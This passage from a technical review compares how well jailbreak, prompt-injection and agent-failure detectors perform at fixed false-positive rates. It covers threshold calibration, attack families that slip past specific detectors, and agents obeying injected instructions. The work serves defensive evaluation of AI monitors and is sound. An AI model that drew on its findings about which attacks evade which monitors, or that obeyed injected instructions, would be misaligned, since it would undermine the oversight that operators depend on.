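Tehabsim and colleagues warn readers not to treat their cross-detector table as a ranking. For every model except Llama-2, they used their own adaptation of GradSafe to models its official setup did not cover, and their version of HiddenDetect is also an adaptation. The warning is justified, because Zhang and colleagues measured a mean AUC of only 0.632 for GradSafe on Llama-3, compared with 0.947 in Tehabsim and colleagues' study, while the two studies' figures for MTK were close, at 0.944 and 0.962. The studies used somewhat different attacks,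 but GradSafe's rank clearly depends on who implemented it.

The realised FPRs also differ. On Llama-3, the 1% thresholds flagged 3 of the 500 benign test prompts for MTK, 3 for GradSafe and 2 for the probe. The probe therefore caught more attacks with no more false alarms, and its lead over MTK does not depend on a port. The evidence that GradSafe outperforms MTK is much weaker. Its lead is only 2.6 percentage points, and a quarter of each average comes from the three PAP families, which have 100 prompts between them. A single detection in the smallest of these, which has 19 prompts, moves the average over all twelve families by 0.4 points.

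### The other three models

On Mistral and Vicuna, the order again depends on the budget:

| Detector | Mistral: AUC | TPR at 1% | TPR at 5% | Vicuna: AUC | TPR at 1% | TPR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.943 | 16.0% | 60.8% | 0.912 | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.786 | 17.8% | 35.0% | 0.806 | 21.3% | 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.626 | 0.8% | 9.4% | 0.930 | 26.8% | 52.9% |

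The results on Mistral resemble those on Llama-3. MTK has the highest AUC and the highest TPR at the 5% false-positive budget, but it trails the probe and GradSafe at 1%. On Vicuna, HiddenDetect has the highest AUC, but MTK has a higher TPR at both budgets. Part of MTK's lead at 1% may come from extra false alarms, because its threshold flagged 2.0% of the benign test prompts and HiddenDetect's flagged 0.6%. The probe, which did best at 1% on Llama-3 and Mistral, came last of the four on Vicuna.

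On Llama-2, the probe ranked first, GradSafe second and MTK third, both by AUC and at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. But the perplexity filter, with a mean AUC of only 0.574, caught 17.1% of attacks at the 1% rate, compared with MTK's 12.5%. The detector with the highest mean AUC also had the highest mean TPR on three of the four models at a 5% false-positive rate, but on only one at 1%.

None of the detectors does well at a 1% false positive rate. The highest mean TPR for an internal detector on any model is 41.6%, achieved by the probe. Real attackers could evade detection more often, because the study used published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors. The TPR also doesn't measure how much harm the detectors prevent, since some of the attack prompts they flag would not have produced anything dangerous. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automated judge had marked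 as harmful, only 3 contained harmful content that someone could act on.

### Families that the average hides

MTK's mean TPR of 74.2% on Llama-3 at 5% is made up of very different results. The table gives its AUC and its TPR at a 5% budget for five of the families:

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
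| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught 1 of the 500 SAA prompts, although its AUC for that family was 0.918. Its mean TPR over the other eleven families was about 81%. An attacker who cannot adapt prompts to the detector can still choose among public attack methods, so the family with the lowest TPR may matter more than the mean.

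The AUC can also rank attack families in the wrong order. On Llama-2, MTK has a slightly higher AUC for SAA than for PAIR, but it catches 11.4% of SAA prompts compared with 76.8% of PAIR prompts.

The perplexity filter, one of the two weakest detectors on Llama-3 by mean AUC, caught every SAA prompt there at a false-alarm budget of 1%. An operator who ran it alongside MTK would therefore catch all of them, and false alarms on the benign test prompts would rise by at most one percentage point. An operator who chose detectors by mean AUC would have rejected the filter. However, it does poorly on attacks written in fluent language, and on Vicuna it caught only a quarter of the SAA prompts.

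All the released SAA prompts contain the same underlying request, which is unusual for an attack family. To check whether this explained the result, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. At a 5% budget, MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the gap was not specific to one request. The problem also extended beyond SAA. Of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20% at a 5% budget. Without SAA, the count is still 9, and in 8 of those the Zulu family meets the criterion.

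### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

As the bound for deception probes showed, attacks can go undetected at a strict FPR despite a high AUC. This happens if their scores cluster just below the threshold. Suppose every attack has the same score and 8.2% of benign prompts score higher. The AUC is then 1 − 0.082 = 0.918, as for SAA on Llama-3, but any threshold that keeps the FPR at 5% misses every attack. If attack and benign scores instead followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.918 would correspond to a TPR of about 63% at a 5% FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues made a similar comparison and concluded that the AUC alone does not explain the low detection rate.

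In an operating-point failure, the detector ranks attacks above most benign prompts, but the attacks don't clear the threshold that the false-positive budget requires. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't rank the attacks above benign prompts. HiddenDetect's AUC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, and the probe's was 0.586. Both detectors caught none of the SAA prompts at a 5% budget, and MTK caught almost none, but for different reasons.

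Allowing a slightly higher FPR may fix an operating-point failure. When MTK's realised FPR on Llama-2 rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, its TPR for SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%. That increase in FPR was 11 extra false alarms among the 500 benign prompts in the test data. Whether they are worth accepting depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with misses. A ranking failure needs a different detector or different training data, because no threshold with an acceptable FPR would help.

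An operating-point failure is also a ranking error, confined to the highest-scoring benign prompts, because an attack missed at a 5% FPR always scores below some benign prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that several detectors separated attacks from benign prompts reasonably well overall but did poorly at strict FPRs, and attributed this largely to badly calibrated scores. However, recalibrating scores as probabilities normally preserves their order, and any change that preserves the order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. Such a change may help an operator choose a threshold, but it cannot raise the TPR at a given FPR.

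In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models that fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Against an attack called PAD, their best signal on the LLaDA models had an AUC of 0.90 but a TPR of only 24% at a 5% FPR. On another model, Dream, a different signal had an AUC of 0.98 and a TPR of 94%. On LLaDA, the average scores of attacks and benign prompts were well apart, but the extreme scores overlapped. Longer responses also made detection harder. At an FPR near 10%, the combined detector on LLaDA-8B caught 82% of direct harmful requests when the response length was 64 tokens but 32% when it was 512. The AUC stayed high at the longer length.

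### Thresholds set on curated prompts

All the thresholds so far came from ToxicChat. Many developers set theirs on curated prompts, which are cleaner than what users type. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect by setting thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applying them to ToxicChat. The realised FPRs were:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
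|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

MTK's thresholds produced between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many false alarms as planned. The researchers calculated that, with a threshold based on only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the realised FPR to about 9%. That might account for most of HiddenDetect's results but not for MTK's. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs, so the size of the calibration set was not the main cause. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds gave FPRs above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

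For MTK and the probe, part of the explanation is that their benign reference data include other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts resemble those data and get low scores, so the threshold ends up too low for prompts from other sources.

A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better than it is. Averaged over the attack families, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 with the Dolly threshold but only 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold. For nanoGCG alone, the TPR fell from 92.9% to 42.9%; the higher figure is close to the 95% in MTK's original evaluation. If the FPR were measured on curated prompts, a report could truthfully give a TPR of 93% at a 5% FPR for a threshold that would flag almost a quarter of real users' benign prompts.

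Changing the benign data does not always raise the false positive rate. Bach and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary instructions, then applied them to XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. None of their signals flagged more than 4.0% of those questions. But researchers wrote the questions for a test, so the result is weak evidence about real traffic.

A threshold can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to a 1% FPR, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version while keeping the probe and benign prompts the same. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. An update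 that raises every score equally has this effect, because it preserves the order of the scores but pushes more benign prompts over the old threshold.

The remedy takes fairly little work. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which required no new labels and brought the false positive rate (FPR) back to its target in all nine comparisons where they report this test. Resetting the threshold restores only the FPR, though. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real prompts, the FPR returned to about 5%, but at this setting MTK missed nearly all SAA prompts on Llama-3.

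### Reference prompts decide which attacks a detector catches

MTK's results also depend on which prompts are in its reference bank. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the bank and kept the test prompts fixed, its TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, so the 100% in the table above was a lucky draw. The mean AUC over all families changed relatively little. Among about 50 random seeds for each model, the one in MTK's published configuration had the highest mean AUC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds.

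The formula for MTK's basic measurement shows why the bank matters. For the k nearest benign references, their average position at a layer is

average position = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

where mⱼ is the number of malicious references that are closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest benign one. With k = 10 and no malicious references nearby, the average is 5.5, and each malicious reference closer than all ten benign ones adds 1. Changing the malicious references therefore changes the score of a prompt that has itself stayed the same.

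To test this directly, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts that resembled SAA attacks, none of them from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary malicious prompts. They refitted the outlier detector and reset the 5% threshold each time, and averaged over three banks. Each cell gives the TPR for SAA, then the mean TPR for the other eleven families:

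| Reference bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| SAA-like replacements | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like references raised detection of SAA from about 1% or less to 100% but lowered detection of the other families by 6 to 7 percentage points. The mean over all twelve families rose on both models, from 72% to 75% on Llama-3, so a reader who saw only the mean would miss the drop in the other families. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was no worse than with the ordinary replacements. On Mistral, the change reduced detection of SAA itself and cut the mean for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

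A developer who learns of a new attack might add examples of it to the reference data and check only whether the detector now catches it. These results suggest also retesting the detector on every other attack family.

### Guard models and prompt-injection filters

Many deployed filters are guard models, separate classifiers that take the text as input rather than another model's internals. Independent tests of these filters at fixed false-positive rates mostly agree with Tehabsim and colleagues' findings.

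Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors of prompt injection on three benchmarks. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, consist of the outputs that an AI agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and customer records. The third, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and answers about code. At a 1% FPR, five of the detectors had these TPRs:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
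|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Liu compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Mozilla.ai had compared nine open guardrails in 2025 and concluded from BIPIA results that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection, which would have misled anyone choosing a filter for an agent.

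In one of Liu's experiments, Sheltron's AUC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when the detector also received the user's request, but its TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it for such inputs.

Horizon-Labs is the main exception to the poor results at a 1% false positive rate. Its results show that a text filter can catch most attacks at that rate when its training inputs resemble the ones it will screen. Liu chose each threshold on the same benign data used for testing, which somewhat inflates every detector's results, and did not test attacks adapted to the detectors.

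Other studies found much lower detection rates. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a language model acting as a judge had the highest AUC on a mixture of prompt-injection datasets, but at a 1% FPR no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks. This is partly because most of the attacks came from BIPIA, on which Prompt Guard 2 did badly in Liu's tests too, and because one of the datasets consists of benign prompts with words that tend to set off detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also used difficult benign prompts. At a 5% FPR on those prompts, one classifier missed more than half of the attacks, even when the evaluators picked the threshold using the test labels. A smaller classifier caught 78.9% of attacks at the same FPR.

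Attack type also matters for text filters. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from the company ProtectAI at the 99% quantile of benign scores. With those thresholds fixed, the share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97% across attack types. The missed attacks scored close to zero on average, so a somewhat lower threshold would not have caught most of them.

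The most important subgroup for an operator may be the harmful requests that the chat model fails to refuse. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, at a setting that flagged about 2% or less of harmless prompts. Its mean TPR was 30% across 24 benchmarks, but it caught only about 5% of 105 harmful requests that the chat model had answered. A guard adds little protection if it catches only requests the model would refuse anyway, but a TPR over all harmful requests counts these the same as requests the model would answer.

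Comparing guard models at their default settings has the same problems. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 models and found that the balance between the two errors varied widely. For some, including the ShieldGemma models, the share of safe content wrongly blocked was much larger than the share of unsafe content missed (the FNR). A lower FNR in such a comparison may only mean that the developer chose a lower threshold.

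False alarms seem to be more predictable than detection. In Liu's tests, the detectors ranked similarly by false positive rate on the two agent benchmarks at their default thresholds, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Their false alarms on ordinary text did not predict this ranking. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of the benign tool outputs in AgentDojo, and PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

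## Alarms for language-model agents: what is counted and how much data is needed

A jailbreak filter usually checks a prompt once. An AI agent that edits a customer database takes many steps within one task, and a monitor that scores every step can raise an alarm at any of them. Evaluators often compute the AUC with one data point per step or per attempt. For the operator, however, the relevant count is the number of tasks with an alarm, because one false alarm at any step may stop the work or send it to a reviewer.

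In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audits activation probes with this difference in mind. In each of four settings, the audit compares a probe with a text-only baseline and with a joint monitor that combines the two.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit that an alarm affects | Benign calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
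| LASR | Whether a chat model will refuse | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | One case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 |

Gao fixed the monitors and rules for the last two settings before generating the test data. The first two settings reuse published data whose earlier results Gao had already seen. The audit has a single author, and the last two settings use the same small agent model, Qwen2.5 7B. The audit is therefore better evidence that certain faults occur than of how often they occur.

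### False alarms per task

Suppose a monitor has an FPR of p on each row, and a safe task gives it n independent chances to raise an alarm. It stays silent throughout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of flagging a safe task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an FPR of 5% per row, the false alarms add up quickly:

| Chances to alarm | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks flagged | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

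To flag only 5% of safe tasks with ten chances in each, the monitor would need an FPR of about 0.5% per row.

Real steps are not independent, since a monitor that flags one step of a task will often flag the next one too. With ten rows per task and a row-level FPR of 5%, the monitor flags 5% of safe tasks if the rows of a task always set off the alarm together, and 50% if no two of them ever do. Collecting more rows would not show which case applies. Gao instead takes the highest score among the safe rows of each unit and sets the threshold on those maxima.

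Network security researchers had already faced the question of what to count. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that comparisons of intrusion detectors depend on whether the evaluator counts packets or flows of traffic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) assumes that an analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, and considers false alarms a bigger problem when the detector classifies individual packets rather than whole sessions.

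The choice of unit can also change which monitor looks better. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict from an agent's steps so far whether its run will fail. They compared it with older methods, including PCA, which learns the usual pattern of actions in successful runs and gives high scores to departures from it. The table compares PCA with the version of PrefixGuard that predicts failure within three steps, on SkillsBench, one of the paper's four benchmarks. Both monitors had a false-alarm limit of 10% of successful runs.

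| Monitor | Area under precision-recall curve, by step | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average share of run left at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | 0.591 | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| PCA | 0.246 | 100% | 9.9% | 6.3% |

PrefixGuard does far better than PCA when scored by step, but when scored by run, PCA catches every failure with slightly more false alarms and about the same warning time. The step-level measure counts only the last steps before a failure as positive, so it penalises high scores earlier in a failing run, even though an operator might welcome an early alarm. PrefixGuard has a real advantage when trained to predict failure at any distance. It then flagged 69.6% of failed runs, and an average of 56% of the run remained at the alarm, counting missed runs as zero.

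### The least data that can support a threshold

Once the operator has settled on a unit, the threshold needs enough benign units behind it. Suppose the false-positive budget is α and the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m benign calibration units. The threshold is strict enough if at least one of those units scored in the top α of all benign scores. Each unit falls outside that top range with probability 1 − α, so all m of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. If the operator accepts a chance of at most δ that this happens, then

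(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, which gives m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality reverses because log(1 − α) is negative. For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, log 0.05 / log 0.95 is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 benign units. With fewer units, even the strictest threshold the data can supply might be too lax.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, published this bound for classifiers in general, and Gao applies it to agents. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a weaker guarantee alongside the strong one. Under the weaker guarantee, the FPR stays within the budget on average over all the calibration sets that an operator might have drawn, but it may exceed the budget for the set that the operator actually has. Their rule for it requires 1/(m + 1) ≤ α at the least.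 The two guarantees have these minimums:

| False-positive budget | Benign units for 95% confidence | Benign units for control on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

Huang and colleagues controlled the false-alarm rate on average, with a limit of 10% of successful runs. Across their benchmarks and prediction distances, the mean realised rates ranged from 7.2% to 13.1%. On τ²-Bench, every version of the monitor exceeded the limit. The method guarantees only an average, but an operator who had promised a rate of at most 10% would have broken that promise on this benchmark.

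Many evaluators use neither guarantee and pick the threshold that 5% of the calibration scores exceed. Tong and colleagues simulated this method 1,000 times on data with known error rates, and only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR at or below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

A certified threshold has to be stricter, which reduces detections. If the operator wants 95% confidence, only one calibration score may lie above the threshold with 100 benign units and a 5% budget. With 1,000 units and a 1% budget, four may, whereas the comparison of jailbreak detectors in the previous section allowed ten. With the minimum number of units, which is 59 for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget, no score may lie above the threshold, so a single unusual benign case can set it for the whole service.

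Published test sets are often smaller than this. The high-stakes data come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which reports TPRs at a 1% FPR. One of its six test sets has 86 medical dialogues, half of them low-stakes. A single false alarm among the 43 low-stakes dialogues gives an FPR of 2.3%, so this set cannot show whether a monitor meets a 1% limit on the FPR.

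The bound also assumes that the calibration units are independent and come from the same population as the cases the monitor will be used on. Ten attempts at the same task count as one unit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports a similar issue in an ordinary reading benchmark with several questions about each passage. The standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34 when questions were grouped by passage instead of treated as independent.

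A certificate for the pooled population doesn't apply to each subgroup within it. To certify a 1% budget separately for each of four tool suites, an operator would need at least 299 benign units from each, or 1,196 in all. The operator would need more to have 95% confidence that all four certificates hold together. No amount of benign data ensures a useful TPR.

### A monitor that cannot set a threshold

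ST-WebAgentBench gives web agents tasks in customer-management software. The test runs supplied 2,237 rows but only 23 independent benign task templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget or the 59 needed for a 5% budget.

Gao's procedure then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Its false positive rate and true positive rate on the test data are both 0%. In a table that reported only false positive rates, this monitor would rank above every working one. Gao therefore records the result as an abstention and leaves both rates blank. The AUCs, 0.874 for the activation probe and 0.850 for the text baseline, do not show that neither monitor has a usable threshold.

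Coarse scores can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues had to change how they scored two of the older methods because the original scores took so few distinct values that no alarm was possible within the FPR budget. Gao handles ties by raising an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, since counting scores equal to it could push the FPR over the budget.

### Testing whether a reversal is more than noise

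On the MUP data, which monitor is better appears to depend on the budget. The activation probe has a slightly higher AUC than the text baseline, and it catches more at the 5% budget but less at 10%.

| Monitor | AUC | TPR, 5% budget | Realised FPR | TPR, 10% budget | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| Activation probe | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
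| Joint monitor | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |

The realised FPRs weaken this reversal. With 69 benign calibration inputs, the certified thresholds were so strict that the "5% budget" comparison was made at an FPR of 1% or less. At each budget, whichever of the probe and the text baseline had more false alarms also caught more harmful cases. At the 10% budget, the text baseline's TPR was 2 percentage points higher than the probe's, but it had two and a half times as many false alarms. An operator might reasonably prefer the probe at both budgets.

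The difference may also be due to chance, which evaluators usually check with a paired bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then runs both detectors on the new set, with their thresholds fixed, and records the difference between their TPRs. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference, or with a difference in the other direction.

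Pairing matters because detectors tend to find the same cases hard. For two detectors whose results vary equally and have a correlation of ρ,

variance of the paired difference = (1 − ρ) × variance of the unpaired difference

so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller recommends the paired version wherever two models answer the same questions. Suppose detector A catches 60 of 100 attacks and detector B catches 50. If A catches everything that B does and ten more, the lead is convincing, since equally good detectors would split ten disagreements so unevenly only about once in 500 trials. If A alone catches 35 attacks and B alone catches 25, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in four. The two totals are the same in both cases. McNemar's test, which *C2-Faith* (2026) uses to compare AI judges, relies on exactly these counts of cases where only one of the two is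 right.

Evaluators should resample related cases as whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Li and colleagues resampled whole agent runs for the prompt-injection probe that reacted to scrambled banners. Their example of an AUC interval with 20 test runs, 0.327 to 0.647, is too wide to show that a probe is at chance.

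For MUP, Gao resampled whole medical specialties 5,000 times:

| Difference in TPR | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| MUP, probe minus text | +12.3 points (−3.9 to +36.3) | −2.0 points (−15.2 to +17.0) |
| MUP, joint minus text | +26.5 points (+15.3 to +42.7) | +7.6 points (−1.9 to +22.1) |
| LASR, probe minus text | +10.6 points (+7.5 to +13.9) | +3.7 points (+0.8 to +6.5) |

Showing a reversal requires a difference at each budget, with an interval that excludes zero. Neither interval for the probe against the text baseline excludes zero, so the data do not establish a reversal. The joint monitor's lead at 5% is well supported. The intervals also omit one source of random variation because they hold the thresholds fixed, and a different set of 69 calibration inputs would have produced different thresholds.

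The text baseline on MUP uses only wording, and a more capable model given the same text might beat the probe. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models that read the input. Their probes had a higher mean AUC than a prompted Llama 3.1 8B but a lower TPR at a 1% FPR. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes inputs and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues consider neither good enough where a false alarm directly affects a user, and suggest using the probe as a first filter that needs little compute.

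### Refusal prediction and training for partial AUC

On LASR, where the monitors predict refusals by Llama 3.2 3B before it writes anything, the probe has a higher AUC than the text baseline (0.934 against 0.899). At the 5% budget, it has a TPR of 71.9% and an FPR of 1.8%, compared with 61.3% and 4.7% for the text baseline. At 10%, it again has more detections and fewer false alarms, so an operator who chose by AUC would have picked the better monitor for either budget. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appear in the published training data, but the probe is still better at both budgets on the other 762.

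The AUC was less useful for deciding how to train the probe. Gao retrained it to maximise the partial AUC for FPRs from 0% to 10%. The full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who selected models by full AUC would have rejected the retrained probe, even though it performed better at that budget. This experiment was exploratory, because Gao had already inspected the test results. A separate attempt to do the same for the 5% budget failed, and the TPR fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. One success and one failure give little reason to expect that training for partial AUC will usually help.

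### AgentDojo: thresholds that failed on new tasks

The AgentDojo test comes closest to real agent monitoring. Gao ran the agent ten times on each of 119 cases. In 602 of these runs, spread over 82 cases, the agent read a tool result with injected instructions and then made another request. The monitors scored each of these runs at that point, before the agent acted.

The results count cases, grouped by the outcomes of their attempts. In 75 cases at least one attempt was safe, and in 38 at least one carried out the attacker's instruction; 31 cases count in both groups. A false alarm is a case in which a safe attempt set off the alarm, and a detection is a case in which an unsafe attempt did. The resulting false-alarm and detection rates differ from the FPR and TPR of a detector that gives one verdict per case.

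| Monitor | Case-level AUC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detections, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detections, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.786 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activation probe | 0.803 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Joint monitor | 0.799 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

A second probe, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.922 when Gao scored every attempt (or rollout) separately. At the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases, and at 10% it detected 4. The threshold only partly explains why detection was so low despite the high AUC. The rest of the explanation is the change from counting attempts to counting cases, since the threshold had to exceed the highest of several safe scores in nearly every calibration case. With 38 cases, detecting none at the 5% budget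 is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

At the 10% budget, the three monitors in the table had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20%. Bad luck in calibration is an unlikely cause. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should produce about 4 false alarms in 75 new cases. Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. The two sets used the same agent and code but different user tasks. As with the jailbreak thresholds set on curated prompts, the certificate did not hold for a different population.

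False alarms also fell unevenly across the agent's tools. At the 5% budget, the text baseline flagged 2.67% of safe cases overall but 14.29% of those in the suite for the messaging service Slack. Both rates come from the same two false alarms, which were among the 14 safe Slack cases. These false alarms are too few to estimate a rate for Slack, but they are a reason not to assume that the pooled rate applies to every tool. All the detections at that budget were also in the Slack suite.

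Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance and labels the test insufficient because it had 38. The test also covers only one type of attack and four tool suites, and the attacker did not adapt to the monitors.

Counting ten attempts as one unit suits a system that may retry a task. The results change considerably for an agent that runs once. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and set a new threshold, the text baseline caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget with no false alarms, compared with 2 of 38 in the main test. Gao repeated this for each of the ten attempts. Only four had enough benign calibration cases to set a threshold for the 5% budget. All ten had enough for the 10% budget, where the text baseline's detection rate ranged from 4.8% to 94.4% depending on the attempt.

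## Google's misuse probes and the choice of error costs

A false-positive budget limits false alarms, but it doesn't settle how many misses are acceptable in return. An operator can instead assign a loss to each kind of error and choose the detector and threshold with the lowest expected loss. Researchers at Google did this for activation probes meant to detect cyberattack requests to the company's Gemini models. Many evaluators use the AUC because they don't know what losses to assign, but statisticians disagree about whether using it avoids that choice.

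### Hand's objection to the AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that anyone who ranks classifiers by AUC is assuming prices after all, and different ones for each classifier. The argument starts from the expected cost per case, for which the first section gave a formula with p as the base rate of harm. Let a miss cost 2c and a false alarm 2(1 − c), with c between 0 and 1, so that the two errors are equally bad at c = 0.5. For each value of c, one threshold gives the lowest expected cost, or loss. It is the score at which a case has a probability c of being benign, because flagging such a case then costs as much on average as letting it pass. An operator who doesn't know c can average the lowest loss over all the values that c might take, with more weight on the likelier ones. Since each value of c has its own best threshold, weights on costs are also weights on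 thresholds. Hand showed that if the weight on each threshold is the share of all cases with that score, then

average lowest loss = 4p(1 − p)(1 − AUC)

(This holds for a ROC curve without dents. For other curves, Hand uses the convex hull.)

A higher AUC therefore means a lower average loss, but the weights in that average come from the detector's own scores. The invented detectors A and B from the first section show how much the weights can differ. Each ROC curve has three straight parts, and each part corresponds to one cost ratio. On a balanced test set, the AUC implies these weights:

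| Part of the curve | A: false alarms that equal one miss | A: weight | B: false alarms that equal one miss | B: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 30.5% | 0.05 | 10.5% |
| Second | 1.45 | 24.5% | 0.13 | 39.5% |
| Third | 3.5 | 45.0% | 9 | 50.0% |

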